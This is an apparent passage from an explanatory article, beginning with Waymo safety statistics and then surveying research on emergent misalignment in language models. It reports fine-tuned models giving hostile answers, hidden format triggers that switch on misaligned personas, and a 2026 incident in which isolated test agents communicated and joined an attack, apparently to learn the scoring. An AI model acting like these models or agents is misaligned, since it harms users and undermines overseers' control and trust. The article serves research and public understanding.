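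Crash rates leave out failures that do not cause collisions, such as the 11 incidents on closed freeways last autumn and the cars that stood still in the power cut. They also cover only the conditions in which Waymo lets its cars drive. Each limit Waymo sets removes some difficult miles from future figures, so a fair comparison has to use human crashes on the same kinds of road in the same weather.

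The average arguably deserves more weight than these incidents get in the news. If Waymo's 95 percent figure is roughly right, passengers who switch to human drivers because the robotaxis have left the freeways may face a higher risk than before. The DMV gave more weight to the construction workers, who never chose to share a closed lane with a robotaxi. Its ban stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which Waymo cannot do with an average over ordinary driving.

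## Language models: how narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues first described this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. Li, Dai and colleagues note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that Betley's team found it by accident.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. According to Nature Asia, the publisher's press service, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, suggesting, for example, that AI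 should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. Their questions leave room for harmful answers (one asks how to make a quick buck), so 20 percent is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that help narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second contained exactly the same code, the flaws alone can't explain the effect, which also depended on whether the user had asked for them.

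Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the result having been discovered by accident.

Narrow training on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also produced the effect.

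### Harmless facts and hidden triggers

Fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned even when no single training example would look harmful to someone checking it. In a 2025 paper on "weird generalisation", Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions asked for an answer in an unusual format. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned.

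Dubiński and colleagues found that several common remedies do not fully remove this kind of behaviour. They mixed bad examples with good ones, trained on good examples afterwards, or presented the bad behaviour as something the user wanted. The models then did well on the standard questions, but some gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the bad examples in their training. The next table shows the share of misaligned answers.

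| Fine-tuning data | Model | Standard questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% (one question, about a fishing trip) |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

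The cues were harmless. In the second and third rows, the cue was a standing instruction to format the answer like Python code. The last row uses Betley and colleagues' own control dataset, which had looked safe. In GPT-4o the same dataset had almost no effect even with the cue (0.3 percent), so the result depends on the model as well as the data. Later training on good conversations left a rate of only 0.41 percent with the cue, but this was still about ten times the rate without it.

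An evaluator who used only the standard questions would have passed all these models, but someone who had read the training data could at least have guessed which cues to try.

### Which character is the model playing?

The leading explanation starts from pretraining, in which a language model learns to continue texts by many kinds of people, real and fictional. To continue a villain's speech well, it needs some model of how villains talk. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training selects and refines one such character, which they call the Assistant, and that chatbot users mostly interact with this character. They work at Anthropic and do not claim the idea is new.

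On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, so the effect of training can be predicted by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in general. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, went on to state that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain this in the same way, since the people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century.

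A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 99 percent on an honest assistant and 1 percent on a malicious one. The honest character would slip a flaw into 1 answer in 100, and the malicious one into 50. A flawed answer therefore multiplies the odds of malice by 50:

- before training: 1 to 99, or 1 percent
- after one flawed answer: 50 to 99, or 34 percent
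- after two: 2,500 to 99, or 96 percent

If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds are multiplied by 1 and do not change, as the second control dataset seemed to show. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this view, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened each one to see what it did. The feature with the strongest effect responded most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary texts, and they named it the "toxic persona".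 Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

This feature could serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until 25 to 75 percent of the data was bad, depending on the subject.

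Wang and colleagues chose their features by how well they controlled misalignment, so the features may only describe a change that had already happened. Two papers from 2026 bear on this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports extracting the relevant patterns of activity before any misaligned model existed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four publicly available models and raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent by strengthening single features. When they searched a million web documents for the texts behind these features, they found many stories of villains and domination.

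However, the internal evidence does not point to a single evil character. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten strongest features involved sarcasm or satire. Different training data also led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature.

### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues think that talk of personas obscures a simpler pattern, in which a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity for each prompt was from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, they had another model rate how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

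They also rewrote training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. Removing the internal direction associated with misalignment in one model did not always reduce misalignment in another. When they took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered them to 1.3 percent.

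The correlation of −0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the network layer where the fit was best. A forecast for a single prompt would be less accurate. Li and colleagues' main argument against personas is also weak. They instructed ordinary models to act evil and found almost no average correlation between distance and evil behaviour (−0.08). But that average includes −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, so the relationship was strong in both models but ran in opposite directions.

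Another explanation is inductive bias. A model can fit flawed code by learning a narrow policy, "write bad code", or a broad one, "do harm". Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad policy is easier to learn. According to Intelligibberish's summary, they found that the general solution has a lower training loss and is more robust to disturbance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to push training towards a narrower result by changing its schedule. They found no strong case of a model that learnt the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Inductive bias is compatible with the persona explanation, because an existing character could make the broad policy easy to learn.

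Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it seems. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow training can cause misalignment, but calls the effect brittle. Wang and colleagues had reported repairing a misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* also found a very quick repair at first, but traced most of it to a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and aligned again. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers after training on odd but harmless preferences. The rates were 5.9 percent for unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5 percent for scatological ones, close to the 4.0 percent others had measured after training on misaligned code. The persona account does not easily explain this, because odd tastes are poor evidence of malice,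 unless they also suggest an unreliable character.

A weakness of the persona account is that it is easy to choose a persona that fits after seeing the results. A flawed answer could come from a malicious, sarcastic or careless character. To compare the explanations, we need to know what each predicts in advance. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad advice about car repairs, and users then ask it how to treat a burn and how to write a sorting program.

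| Explanation | Prediction for the two requests |
|---|---|
| Change of character | Harm in both, in whatever form suits the character (a saboteur hides a bug, a joker gives absurd advice) |
| Distance from the training data | More harm in the medical answer, because it is also advice, and less in the program |
| Broad policy is easier to learn | Harm in both, in nearly every training run, unless the data make the broad policy costly |
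| Superficial features of the data | Results that change with the length or layout of the training answers |

The findings on triggers fit the second row best, but Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model may learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts. That amendment makes the first two rows hard to tell apart. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the cause as contested. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, which should make such predictions easier to test than a single rate does.

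Even a perfect description of the Assistant might not be enough to predict a chatbot's behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of this test, the same model before post-training gave the preferred result a probability of around 50 percent. The Assistant's preferences affected the text even though the user was speaking. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle whether the network has aims of its own beyond the character.

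### Forecasting from the training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone can predict these effects before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster uses a description of the model, the data and the failure to estimate the probability that training will clearly increase that failure. The final test paired the five most capable models with datasets that had not been used to build the forecasters.

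Leading language models did badly when asked directly to predict whether a failure would increase. Chen and colleagues measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

A purpose-built method scored 0.80. One language model inspects the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly these patterns push towards each failure. A simple formula then combines the ratings with how often each failure had increased in earlier experiments and how often the model being trained already showed it. The method's Brier score was 0.134. Failures increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, so a forecaster who always answered 22 percent would score about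 0.172. The method's error is roughly a fifth lower than that, which is useful but far from reliable.

The formula relied almost entirely on one number, the strongest push towards any of the 16 failures, so data that push hard towards one kind of misbehaviour tend to increase other kinds too. We would expect this from both the persona account and the idea that broad policies are easier to learn. Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the model. However, they measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the method to clean real training data, the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

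### Tendencies, training runs and single answers

A forecast of a dataset's effect describes a tendency, and any one training run may depart from it, as the hundred BERT runs did. Irregular patterns can also be systematic. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good conversations, the overall rate of misaligned answers under the cue rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions the rate peaked at a middling share and then fell. They checked this with six training runs per mixture, and the difference was too large to be chance.

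In another experiment, the results depended much more on the random seed. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data again, this time with a standing instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This technique, called inoculation prompting, gives the model a harmless explanation for the odd answers. Of ten models trained with different seeds, four never claimed to be Hitler in later tests without the instruction, and three did so in at most 1 percent of answers. For one model, the technique failed altogether. When the researchers told the models to be funny when role-playing, some still never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90 percent of answers.

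One finished model also varies from answer to answer, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this variation into a measure of how models fail. They ask the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

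For programming tasks, each automatic test of the code is scored 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The table shows the totals for three invented models over two tests.

| Model | Chance of passing each test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
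| A | 100% and 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% and 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% and 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A and B pass the same number of tests on average, but only A's failures are predictable. C has the highest error-incoherence of the three, although it fails far less often than the others and its variance is lower than B's. Error-incoherence can therefore rise because a model has stopped making consistent mistakes and now makes only occasional ones.

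Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected from statistical theory, but an agent can't do this with an irreversible action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

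The researchers conclude that very capable AI systems working on hard tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The experiments only partly support this. Most of the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believe the models' training had rewarded the right thing. They accept that bias could dominate if training rewards the wrong thing. The CoinRun agents show that a wrong goal can also come from a correct reward. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured only how much the wording and content of the answers varied, and a system can pursue one aim in many words.

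Splitting error into bias and variance can be misleading in cases of emergent misalignment. Suppose narrow training raises a model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 20 percent on every test question, when the right rate is zero. Its error is 0.2, its squared bias 0.04 and its variance 0.16, so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.8. By this measure its errors are mostly incoherent. Yet its bad answers lean in the same direction, and an observer can predict that about one in five answers will be bad, though not which ones.

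### Written principles

Developers have also tried to make their models more predictable by publishing descriptions of how the models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, but includes a short list of things Claude must never do. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but says they can't anticipate every situation. It also warns that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the person, might generalise from this that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on structure. It ranks instructions by who gives them, and separates rules that nobody may override from defaults that developers or users can change.

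Publishing a principle does not by itself make it an explicit rule inside the trained model. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as an attempt to create a new kind of character for training to draw out. They also give an example of why a rule may be too coarse. A developer can teach a model to keep its instructions confidential by training it to say either that it has none or that it can't share them. Both replies follow the rule, but the first is a lie, and according to the persona account, training on it would make the model more willing to lie elsewhere.

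There is some evidence that written descriptions affect a model's behaviour without demonstrations. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining texts made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. These experiments support the general approach, but they did not compare judgement with rules or measure how much either company's document improves behaviour in situations that training did not cover.

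In inoculated models, an instruction can trigger the behaviour it forbids. When Dubiński and colleagues gave their models the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", some claimed to be Hitler, apparently because the instruction shares most of its words with the one used in training. The models had learnt to respond to the phrase, and adding "never" did not reliably reverse its effect.

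### Agents that work for a long time

Most of these tests consist of one question and one answer, while agents may work for hours and affect one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had likely broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, this looks more like many agents pursuing the same unintended goal than like an industrial accident, although the 700 agents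 are not independent evidence of this because they could influence one another. The test's designers had assumed that the agents could not communicate, and testing one agent alone could not have shown what they would do once they could.
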